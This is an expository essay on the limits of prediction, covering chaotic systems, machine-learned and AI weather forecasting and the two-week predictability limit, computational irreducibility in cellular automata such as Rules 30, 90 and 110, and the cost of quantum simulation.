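Some chaotic systems have several possible long-run behaviours. If we change the 28 in Lorenz's equations to 24.5, some starting states lead to permanent chaos and others to steady circulation in one direction. The long-run average of x is zero in the chaotic case and about 7.9 or −7.9 in the steady ones. A forecaster who does not know the starting state well enough to tell which case applies cannot predict even this average.

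In other systems, the conditions change. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (Kaib and Raymond, 2025) simulated thousands of futures in which other stars pass near the Sun. These stars raised the chance that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable within 5 billion years by 50 to 80%. The strength of the closest encounter is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so the probabilities depend on which stars come near. They also depend heavily on using the right law of gravity. Laskar reports that with Newton's gravity alone, the chance of a planetary collision within 5 billion years would be about 60% instead of 1%.

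Changing conditions are less of a problem when a forecaster knows how they will change. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, using a system that switches between regular cycles and chaos as a parameter changes. Given the parameter's future values, their model reproduced both kinds of behaviour, while Google's general forecasting model TimesFM-3 did not. They leave open whether the approach can work when some outside influences are unknown.

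### Forecasts by machine learning

A forecaster who does not know a system's equations can sometimes learn them from data. In *Model discovery for dynamical systems with complex-valued product units* (2026), a program recovered the exact equations of a variant of Lorenz's system in seven of ten runs with 3,000 data points, and in nine of ten with 5,000.

Other methods learn to predict the next state without writing down the equations. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, compared results for Lorenz's 1963 system, counting a forecast as valid until its error reached half the system's typical variation. Forecasts from a 1992 neural network stayed valid for one or two Lyapunov times, and the best methods before theirs reached about 13. Their own method, which fits polynomials that turn the current state into the state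 a short time later, reached 36. It calculates with more than 150 digits to avoid rounding errors.

Their data were 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits. For that precision, the horizon formula also gives about 36 Lyapunov times. A conventional program that used the true equations and the same rounded starting state stayed accurate for 34.7 Lyapunov times, slightly less than the learned model's 35.7. In a test with a more accurate conventional program, the two were statistically indistinguishable, at 35.8 and 35.6. With data stored to more than 150 digits, the learned model reached 105 Lyapunov times, but the formula would allow over 300. None of these results exceeded the formula's limit, although the best reached it.

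Schötz and Boers conclude that chaotic systems "can, in principle, be predicted over arbitrarily long timescales" if measurements are numerous and precise enough. This agrees with the formula, but that precision is hard to achieve. A forecast of 105 Lyapunov times requires measurements accurate to about 46 digits, while the best atomic clocks are accurate to about 18 or 19 and an ordinary thermometer to three or four. With three digits, the limit is about six Lyapunov times.

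Better models cannot make up for poor measurements of the starting state. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) shows that the model's error adds to the initial error δ₀, and chaos amplifies both. In the horizon formula, δ₀ becomes δ₀ + cε, where ε is the model's error at each step and c is a constant. Once ε is small compared with δ₀, improving the model further barely extends the horizon. Noisy training data also make the model worse. In *Watch your neighbors* (2026), forecasts stayed accurate for less time as noise increased, for all three training methods tested.

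A reasoner can improve its estimate of the present state by using all past measurements as well as the latest one, but older measurements quickly become less useful because their errors have had time to grow. Suppose someone measures Lorenz's system every 0.03 time units, with independent errors of equal size. If errors grow at the average rate, even an endless record reduces the present error in the growing direction only about fourfold, which extends the forecast by about one and a half Lyapunov times.

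For longer periods, researchers judge models by whether they reproduce the system's statistics. Hemmer and colleagues found that general forecasting models often drift towards a constant value or a simple cycle. Their much simpler model, DynaBase, finds the most similar moment in the past data and uses what happened next. In *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026), DynaBase closely reproduced all the Lyapunov exponents of a ten-variable chaotic system without being trained on it.

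Learning the exact dynamics becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. Schötz and Boers tested their method on versions of another Lorenz model with up to nine variables. A polynomial of degree eight has 24,310 terms with nine variables, but about 350 billion with a hundred. Weather models have many millions of variables.

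## Weather forecasting as a test of the chaos limit

In an ordinary chaotic system, more precise measurement always extends a forecast, if only slowly. But in 1969, Edward Lorenz argued from his calculations that weather forecasts fail after a finite time, however small the initial error. The usual estimate of that time is about two weeks. Researchers have since used AI weather models to test this limit. Some results suggest that the limit is twice as long, while others suggest that the models lack the process that causes the limit.

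### Why smaller errors stop helping

A low-pressure system a thousand kilometres across contains many clouds, and each cloud contains many smaller eddies. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that errors in forecasting the low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. Motions of different sizes affect one another, so an error in the eddies spreads to the clouds and then to the whole system. Lorenz had this in mind when he asked in 1972 whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

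A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that a model with perfect observations gives good forecasts for seven days, and that a faster computer then allows boxes half as wide. If errors at the newly included scale grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only half of seven days. The next halving gains a quarter of seven days, and so on:

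7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Under ordinary chaos, every halving would add as much as the first.

| Halvings of the box width | Ordinary chaos | Lorenz's 1969 argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 14 days | 12.3 days |
| 3 | 17.5 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 42 days | 13.99 days |

Palmer chose these numbers as an illustration. How much faster errors grow at small scales depends on how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Let k be the wavenumber, which is high for small eddies, and E(k) the energy at that wavenumber. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give the time an error takes to spread from one scale to the next, twice as large, as roughly proportional to

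(k³E(k))^(−1/2).

If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), this time is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). In measured winds, p is about 3 at scales above 400 km and about 5/3 below. With p = 5/3, halving the eddy size multiplies the duration of a step by 0.63, so all the steps from infinitely small eddies up to a given size add up to 2.7 times the last step. With p = 3, every step would take equally long, and the horizon would again grow without limit. Leung and colleagues simulated the p = 3 case and found that the steps still became slightly shorter at smaller scales, so the horizon may be finite even there.

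In Lorenz's model, individual cumulus clouds can be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. According to Rotunno and Snyder's *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), the main objection to the model is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy spectrum that does not match them. But Leung and colleagues note that the spectrum affects predictability much more than the choice of equations does.

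A finite forecast horizon seems to conflict with deterministic laws and, for two-dimensional fluids, with a theorem. Under the theorem, the error at any later time is at most a constant times the initial error, so a small enough initial error would allow a forecast of any length. Leung and colleagues resolve the conflict by showing that this constant grows as a model includes finer eddies, until the eddies are so small that viscosity smooths them out. In air, that happens at roughly a millimetre. The lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere contain about 5 × 10²⁷ cubic millimetres, and a reasoner of any intelligence would have to know the motion in all of them before its forecast errors grew as they do in ordinary chaos.

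### Where the two-week figure comes from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Later simulations gave a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

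In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested the limit with ICON, a physics-based weather model. They ran groups of five forecasts from slightly different starting states. The starting differences ranged from the size of today's errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere down to a thousandth of that size. As they shrank to about a tenth of today's errors, the prediction horizon grew steadily, as it does under ordinary chaos. Below that, smaller differences grew faster, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The fast growth began in storm clouds. In the most detailed version of the model, with a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences rose about 100,000-fold in 12 hours.

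The estimate of 12 to 13 days depends partly on the threshold Selz and Craig chose. They counted a forecast as lost when the differences reached a quarter of their long-run energy. All their forecasts also started on the same day in June 2021.

Today's forecasts start with errors large enough to grow directly at the scale of whole weather systems, so the butterfly effect does not yet limit them. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise found that the largest starting errors in simulations of two winter storms were at the largest scales. Forecasters can therefore still extend useful forecasts by reducing starting errors. By one estimate that Vonich and Hakim cite, a tenfold reduction would extend them to about 15 days in the middle latitudes.

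### Thirty-day hindcasts

Vonich and Hakim's own experiments seem to exceed the limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast takes the weather at two moments six hours apart and predicts the weather six hours after the second. Repeating this step gives longer forecasts.

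Because GraphCast is a neural network, Vonich and Hakim could calculate how changing each number in the starting state would affect the forecast's error. They ran a forecast, compared it with ERA5 data for the following days, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. They compared only the first two days to begin with, then gradually added more.

They did this for 732 starts, two on each day of 2020, using 14 days of later weather. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 starts they used 32 days of later weather. Forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns from these starts had useful skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful if its anomaly correlation is at least 0.6. This number measures how well the pattern of predicted departures from normal conditions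 matches the real one, and a perfect match is 1.

These are hindcasts, or forecasts of weather that has already happened. Nobody could have made them at the time, because their starting states were adjusted to 32 days of later weather.

Hindsight of this kind helps in any chaotic system. With the doubling rule described earlier, someone who notes whether each of the first 30 results is above or below one half can work out 30 binary digits of the starting number. A "forecast" from those digits reproduces all 30 observations but is useless for the 31st. GraphCast is chaotic too. Small differences double about once a day, so a change of one part in a billion grows to full size in 30 days, and tiny adjustments to the starting state can steer the forecast a month later. Vonich and Hakim had to switch to more precise arithmetic for the longer hindcasts because the adjustments became so small.

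Their argument for a longer limit does not depend on making such forecasts in real time. They reason that if small-scale errors ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no forecast from any starting state on GraphCast's coarse grid, with boxes about 110 km wide, should follow the real weather for a month. Yet they found starting states that produced such forecasts for every date they tried. The adjustments to the starting states were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. On average, the adjustments strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon data also suggest that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak. But most of each adjustment was specific to its date, and adding the average adjustment alone to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%.

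### Errors in the starting state or in the model

Adjustments that brought the starting states closer to the truth should also improve forecasts by other models. Vonich and Hakim tested the 732 adjusted states in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. Its average error fell most on day four, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of its forecasts became worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather takes in only one of the two starting moments that GraphCast uses. The rest suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

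In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, with a separate small correction for each of 36 starts. This reduced the ten-day error by about 86%, roughly as much as adjusting the starting state did. Since either change could explain the later weather, a good fit could not show whether the starting state or the model had been wrong.

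The researchers then used Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, they made the improvement through the correction to GraphCast. With this check, the reduction in error over ten days from adjusting the starting states fell from 79% to 31% for GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% for Pangu-Weather. Less than half of GraphCast's original improvement therefore came from changes that also helped another model. Even those changes might not be closer to the truth, because both models were trained on ERA5 and may share its errors.

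In a last experiment, Vonich and Hakim let the correction to GraphCast differ on each day of the forecast, and the result fitted the later weather even better. Such a flexible correction can fit the details of one stretch of weather without capturing anything general about the atmosphere. For this reason, they now say they are less certain that their 30-day hindcasts are evidence of a longer limit.

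### AI models without a butterfly effect

Selz and Craig also tested six AI weather models with differences in starting conditions a thousand times smaller than today's errors. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, errors grew at the same steady rate however small they were. If the real atmosphere behaved like this, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

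GraphCast and some other models showed fast early error growth, and in GraphCast the forecast horizon levelled off at 15 to 17 days. But this growth came from rounding errors scattered across the globe, whereas in ICON it was concentrated in areas of rain. In two of the models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

Four newer models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, did somewhat better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that errors spread from small scales to large ones in all four, but that the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. This is weaker evidence than Selz and Craig's because three of the models started with differences at the 400 km scale that were already about as large as they could get, leaving little room for fast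 growth. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with much smaller differences at that scale, but they did not grow as expected.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining in the training data, ERA5, which leaves out most of the small, fast motions through which tiny errors grow. To test this, they used a simpler system devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables standing for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones standing for small-scale motions. They trained 12 neural networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. When trained on the complete data, a network had rapid error growth similar to the real system's, but its errors in forecasting the slow variables were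 about seven times larger than the first network's.

They think the forecasts are better because the coarse data still reflect the average effect of clouds on large weather systems. A network can learn this effect without following each cloud, much as the gas law gives a pressure without following each molecule. It then avoids the errors that would come from forecasting the clouds badly.

Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. It consists of four networks, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. The 24-hour network, applied repeatedly, gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour network did so for only 2.0 days. Error growth in the 1-hour network looked more like that in a physics-based model, with small errors growing fastest and spreading to larger scales.

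The fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days may also have a simpler cause. To forecast two days ahead, the 1-hour network runs 48 times and the 24-hour network only twice, so the 1-hour network can add its own errors many more times. Its designers meant it only to fill in the hours between longer steps. It also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat as a warning sign. The simpler system provides better evidence for their explanation, because networks trained only on its slow variables had slow error growth even with the shortest steps.

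### Is the limit longer than two weeks?

One reading of these results is that the two-week limit came partly from the models scientists used to estimate it. Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms, and he later acknowledged this criticism. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows*, a 2001 study that argued against Lorenz's picture, found that interactions among many motions can make the largest ones more predictable. If small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly, AI models that lack the butterfly effect may be missing little of importance, and the hindcasts may show real predictability.

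On the other reading, the AI models lack the physics that sets the limit, so they cannot show that the limit is longer. Storm clouds disturb the real atmosphere. A model that omits them can forecast well for ten days, while today's larger errors dominate, and still greatly overestimate how far ahead prediction is possible. This reading currently has better support. It explains why most of the hindcast improvement did not transfer to a second model, and simulations that include storm clouds show the fast error growth that Lorenz's argument requires.

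The exact limit remains uncertain because nobody can run the real weather twice, once with a small disturbance and once without, so every estimate relies on a model. If real-time forecasts regularly predicted individual weather systems three weeks ahead, a two-week limit would be wrong. Vonich and Hakim do not yet know how to find their improved starting states without data on the later weather, which a real-time forecast would not have.

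### What real-time forecasts achieve

Real-time forecasts of large-scale weather patterns now remain useful for about ten days, well short of any of these estimates of the limit. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), Lorenz judged that ten-day forecasts could become as good as seven-day forecasts were then. Forecasters have since gained roughly a day of lead time per decade, through better observations, better models and faster computers.

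Chen and colleagues report that AI models outperform the best physics-based models on standard measures up to ten days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But each forecast still has to start from fresh observations of the atmosphere.

Some weather is easier to predict than average. Forecasters can recognise it by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and seeing how far they spread apart. Palmer describes how relief agencies use the resulting probabilities to send food, water and medicine before a disaster strikes. Averaging the forecasts also removes unpredictable details, which by one estimate extends some forecasting skill to about 23 days.

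Slow changes in the ocean and on land allow even longer forecasts. ECMWF, the European weather centre, lists sea-surface temperatures, soil moisture and sea ice among the conditions that help. Forecasters can use El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, to predict months ahead that a season will probably be wetter or drier than usual in some regions, but not which days it will rain.

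## Computational irreducibility: processes with no shortcut

Some systems follow a law that fits on one line and start from a state that, unlike the atmosphere's, can be known exactly. The only obstacle to predicting them is the length of the calculation. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many such systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut saves much of the work. His main examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that all update at once, each according to its neighbours.

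The simplest cellular automata have a single row of cells, each live (1) or dead (0). A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule gives an outcome of 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight outcomes as a binary number.

### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes live if exactly one of its two neighbours is live. A single live cell grows into a pattern of nested triangles, and a formula gives the state of any cell directly. After t steps, the cell i places to the right of the start is live if t + i is even and the binomial coefficient C(t, k) is odd, where k = (t + i)/2. This works because C(t, k) counts the routes by which the first cell can influence that cell, and under Rule 90 routes cancel in pairs.

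A theorem of the mathematician Édouard Lucas makes it possible to tell whether C(t, k) is odd without calculating it. The coefficient is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. For step 1,000, t is 1111101000 in binary. The cell at position 232 has k = 616, or 1001101000, so it is live. The cell at position 200 has k = 600, or 1001011000, which has a 1 where t has a 0, so it is dead. Each answer takes ten comparisons, while simulating the pattern up to that step takes about a million cell updates. At step one million, the formula takes 20 comparisons and the simulation about a trillion updates.

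Rule 30 looks almost as simple. Each cell takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is live. From one live cell, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. Stripes soon form on the left side, but the column below the first cell looks like a series of coin tosses, and nobody has found a formula for it.

In 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether live and dead cells occur equally often in it, and whether computing its nth cell takes an effort of at least order n (Silicon UK, *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*). Simulation takes about n² updates, so even if the answer to the last question is yes, a much faster method could still exist. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that the column does not become periodic in its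 first billion steps, but this does not rule out its doing so later.

The questions were still open in autumn 2026. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the column never becomes permanently live or permanently dead, but the proof does not cover repeating cycles of two or more steps.

Other parts of the Rule 30 pattern do have shortcuts. The diagonals parallel to the pattern's edges all eventually repeat, and Nersissian (2026) studied them in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*. On the eighth diagonal from the right-hand edge, three parity tests like the one for Rule 90 give the value of any cell, and the values repeat every 32 steps. But the periods grow without limit on deeper diagonals, and the central column crosses a new diagonal at every step. Finding the formula for each diagonal could take as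 much work as running the automaton.

### Defining a shortcut

Wolfram informally defines a system as computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to go through all n steps. Zwirn and Delahaye point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) that this is too strict if taken literally. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swap them back in the last row. It would count as another way to get the answer because it never passes through the automaton's own states, but it would save no work.

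The definition also has to cover all values of n at once, because the fastest program for any single step is one that already contains the answer and prints it. It must also ignore constant-factor speedups, because almost any program on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can run twice or ten times as fast if the machine has a larger set of symbols.

Zwirn and Delahaye's formal definition starts from the fastest program that writes out the states for steps 1, 2 and so on up to n, which takes time T(n). Another program approximates this fastest program if it writes out intermediate results r₁ to rₙ, and a fixed converter can quickly turn each one into the true state for that step. In the version in *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn 2023), "quickly" means within roughly T(n)/n, the average time per step. The process is computationally irreducible if every program that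 predicts it for all n works through such an approximation. The version of Rule 30 with swapped digits is an approximation in this sense, so it no longer counts as avoiding the step-by-step simulation. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can predict an irreducible process substantially faster than the fastest step-by-step simulation.

This definition assumes that a fastest program exists. Some artificial problems have none, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) sets such problems aside, since researchers generally think no natural problem behaves this way. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has proved any process meets the definition. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that such a proof was out of reach, even for the most promising candidates.

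### How irreducibility differs from chaos and undecidability

Rule 90 magnifies small changes much as a chaotic system does. If someone flips one starting cell, the region that can differ widens by one cell on each side at every step. But the starting row consists of 0s and 1s, so an observer can know it exactly and use the formula to predict every cell. Rule 30 is hard to predict even when the observer knows the starting row exactly.

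Better equipment also extends predictions much further than it does in a chaotic system. Simulating n steps of Rule 30 takes about n² updates, so a computer a hundred times faster can simulate ten times as many steps in the same time.

Undecidability is a stronger limit than irreducibility, but it applies to a different kind of question. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, it is undecidable whether a given starting pattern will ever die out. The state after a million steps is decidable, because a program can simulate a million steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, use "undecidable" and "irreducible" interchangeably, but the difference matters to anyone who needs a forecast for a particular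 date. Such a forecast can be slow to calculate, but it is never undecidable if the law and the starting state are known exactly and the process runs in definite steps.

### What mathematicians have proved

Some calculations certainly have no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Some problems, for example, can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input. The proof uses a program D that reads the text of another program, runs that program on that text for a limited time, and gives the opposite answer. No much faster program can always agree with D, because it would finish within the time limit when run on its own text, and D would then give the opposite answer for that text.

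Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can substantially speed up a universal machine (one that can run any program) on every input. This doesn't settle the case of Rule 30, because nobody knows whether it is universal.

Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that patterns in its cells can move and collide in ways that carry out any computation. His construction was extremely slow, but in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster one, which showed that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and P-complete problems are the hardest of these to speed up with parallel computing. If many processors could predict t steps of Rule 110 in a time that grew only like a power of log t, they could achieve a similar speedup for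 every problem in P. Computer scientists expect that this is impossible, but their conjecture, that P differs from a class called NC, is unproved.

Neary and Woods's construction and the time hierarchy theorem together prove, without relying on a conjecture, that no formula as fast as Rule 90's works for every starting pattern of Rule 110. Such a formula would let programs solve some problems much faster than the theorem allows. But a method that reduced n² updates to n^1.5 would still be compatible with everything proved so far.

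There are similar results for physics. The behaviour of a quantum system follows from its Hamiltonian, a mathematical description of its energy. Fast-forwarding the system means simulating its behaviour over a time t with much less than t units of work. In *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements*, Atia and Aharonov (2017) showed that a quantum computer can do this for several families of systems, including some in which disorder traps electrons in place. They also showed that no general method exists unless BQP = PSPACE, which few researchers believe. If it were true, quantum computers could quickly solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time.

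Another proof avoids that assumption by limiting how the simulator gets its information. It uses a quantum system whose behaviour reveals whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. Determining this takes a number of look-ups proportional to n, so simulating the system does too.

The look-ups could still all happen at once, so many quantum processors working together might finish sooner. In *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation*, Chia, Chung and colleagues (2023) proved that this is impossible for some systems if the simulator can learn about the system only by querying a random function. When the simulator has the full description, their proof relies on a cryptographic assumption about hash chains. A hash chain applies a scrambling function to a number, then to the result, and so on, and cryptographers assume that nobody can skip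 a step. All these theorems concern families of systems that include specially constructed hard cases, so a particular molecule or material might still have a shortcut.

### Undiscovered shortcuts

Most claims of irreducibility rest on failed searches for a shortcut. Repeated squaring shows how weak that evidence can be. It consists of squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by N, and repeating with that remainder. Cryptographers widely use it as a calculation that has to be done one step at a time, but anyone who knows the prime factors of N can skip ahead.

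Suppose N is 33 and the starting number is 2. Squaring a hundred times gives 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Because 33 is 3 × 11, only the last digit of that exponent affects the remainder after division by 33. The digit is 6, and 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 31. When N has hundreds of digits, its factors are very hard to find on an ordinary computer. But a large enough quantum computer could find them quickly, so Chia and colleagues could not use repeated squaring in their proof.

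The history of matrix multiplication is a longer example. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the school method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found that multiplying two-by-two matrices can be done with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix, his method reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of work brought it down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2.

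In October 2026, OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method has a lower exponent. Andreas Maier described both results in an article that month. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows takes about a trillion operations by the school method and a billion by the new one. Most of the operations that had seemed necessary were therefore avoidable, and a better reasoner found a way to avoid them. The proof means that no reasoner can avoid the remaining billion, which is ten times the hundred million that an exponent of 2 would have allowed.

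Accepting an approximate answer does not always help either. In October 2026, OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A standard method for splitting a network into two groups, with as many links as possible between them, always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which none is known. This limit applies to guarantees for the hardest networks, and many real networks are easier.

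A shortcut can also appear partway through a process. Langton's ant is an imaginary insect that walks on a grid, turning left or right according to the colour of each square and changing the colour as it leaves. From an empty grid, it wanders seemingly at random for about 10,000 steps, then begins to repeat a 104-step pattern that carries it off in a straight line. After that, simple arithmetic gives its position at any later step. Someone who simulated only the first 9,000 steps could easily think the process was irreducible.

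### Coarse-graining irreducible automata

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld objected that physicists seldom want to know the state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they looked for coarse descriptions of all 256 elementary rules. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and gave each possible block a label, using fewer labels than there were possible blocks. They then ran the original rule for N steps. The coarse description works only if the old labels of a block and its two neighbours always determine the block's new label. In that case, the labels form a cellular automaton that predicts the coarse pattern exactly.

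Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and labelled a block 1 only if all three cells were live. The labels then follow Rule 128, under which a live block stays live only if both its neighbours are live. A run of live blocks therefore loses one block from each end at every coarse step, which is three steps of the original rule. We can calculate without a simulation that a run of nine blocks disappears after five coarse steps, or 15 original steps. But the labels leave out the patterns of single and double live cells that make Rule 146 look random.

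Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. These did not always make prediction easier, because many of the rules were already easy to predict and others turned into coarse rules about as complex as the originals. For Rule 110, the only one of the 256 that they considered proven irreducible, they found a coarse description that is completely predictable, but it captures only the fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the start. They found no coarse description for the other 16 rules, including Rule 30, and did not know whether this was because they lacked computing power or for a deeper reason.

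Coarse-graining can discard two kinds of detail. The first kind has no effect on the future, so ignoring it loses nothing. The second kind affects individual cells, so two starting rows with the same labels can develop very differently cell by cell. The coarse description still works because those differences never change a label. A complex rule can be reduced to a simple one only by discarding the second kind of detail, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

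In their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. Sornette (2025) goes further in *Mastering Uncertainty*, writing that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the right variables. He gives the gas law as an example. However, the gas law is useful because people want to know the pressure, whereas Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any coarse quantity that satisfied their condition. A law about some other quantity doesn't help someone who needs the centre cell of Rule 30 at step one trillion.

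### Wolfram's pockets of reducibility

Wolfram says in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that irreducible systems are partly predictable because every such system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that one can work out with limited effort. In his view, science has succeeded by concentrating on these pockets, and AI could help find more of them. But he thinks that questions outside them will always remain, so he answers "inevitably and firmly no" to whether AI can solve all of science.

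Wolfram bases this on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that no reasoner's computations are more sophisticated than those of the systems it tries to predict. This is a hypothesis, and neither the time hierarchy theorem nor the universality of Rule 110 implies that it holds for most natural systems. The argument also does not establish how many of the questions people care about lie outside the pockets of reducibility. Wolfram replies that we often have to face such questions when studying nature, but he does not estimate how often.

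Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find shortcuts in a cellular automaton. The network had about 800,000 parameters and trained on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. Given the first half of a pattern, it usually continued the simple parts correctly but the complicated parts only roughly. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because the network was tiny by current standards and learned only from examples. A more capable system could study the rule itself and look for a proof, as OpenAI's models did with matrix multiplication.

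An AI system that knows the rule and the starting row can run the automaton and get every cell right, even if no shortcut exists. Irreducible processes take a lot of computation to predict, but irreducibility makes measurement necessary only where nature carries out the process faster or with fewer resources than a computer can simulate it.

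## When an experiment is cheaper than the calculation

Many chemical reactions finish long before a computer could simulate them. A chemist can often mix two liquids and see within a minute whether they react. Calculating the same thing from quantum mechanics can take weeks and still give the wrong answer.

Some people who write about very capable AI conclude that experiments mostly save computation. Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and light in everyday conditions, and those laws fit on a page. On this view, scientists needed experiments to find the laws, but a superintelligence with enough computing power could work out the rest from them.

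This cannot be true of every quantity, because the laws alone do not determine what the world contains. For example, the sequence of a human protein cannot be derived from quantum mechanics, because it depends on how humans evolved. The position is more plausible when people know the laws, the constants and the starting state, and have only the calculation left to do. Even then, the calculation may be far too long for any computer.

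### How long the calculations are

The simplest quantum particle, such as an electron whose spin can point up or down, has two levels. Two of these particles have four joint arrangements, three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ. An exact quantum state assigns each arrangement a complex number, its amplitude, whose squared size gives the probability of finding that arrangement. Fifty particles need about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, which would fill 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Three hundred particles need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

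An experiment does not reveal these amplitudes either, because measuring 300 particles gives only 300 yes-or-no answers. People usually want a single number, such as an energy, which may be easy to calculate even when the full state is too large to write down. If the 300 particles do not affect one another, 600 amplitudes describe them all.

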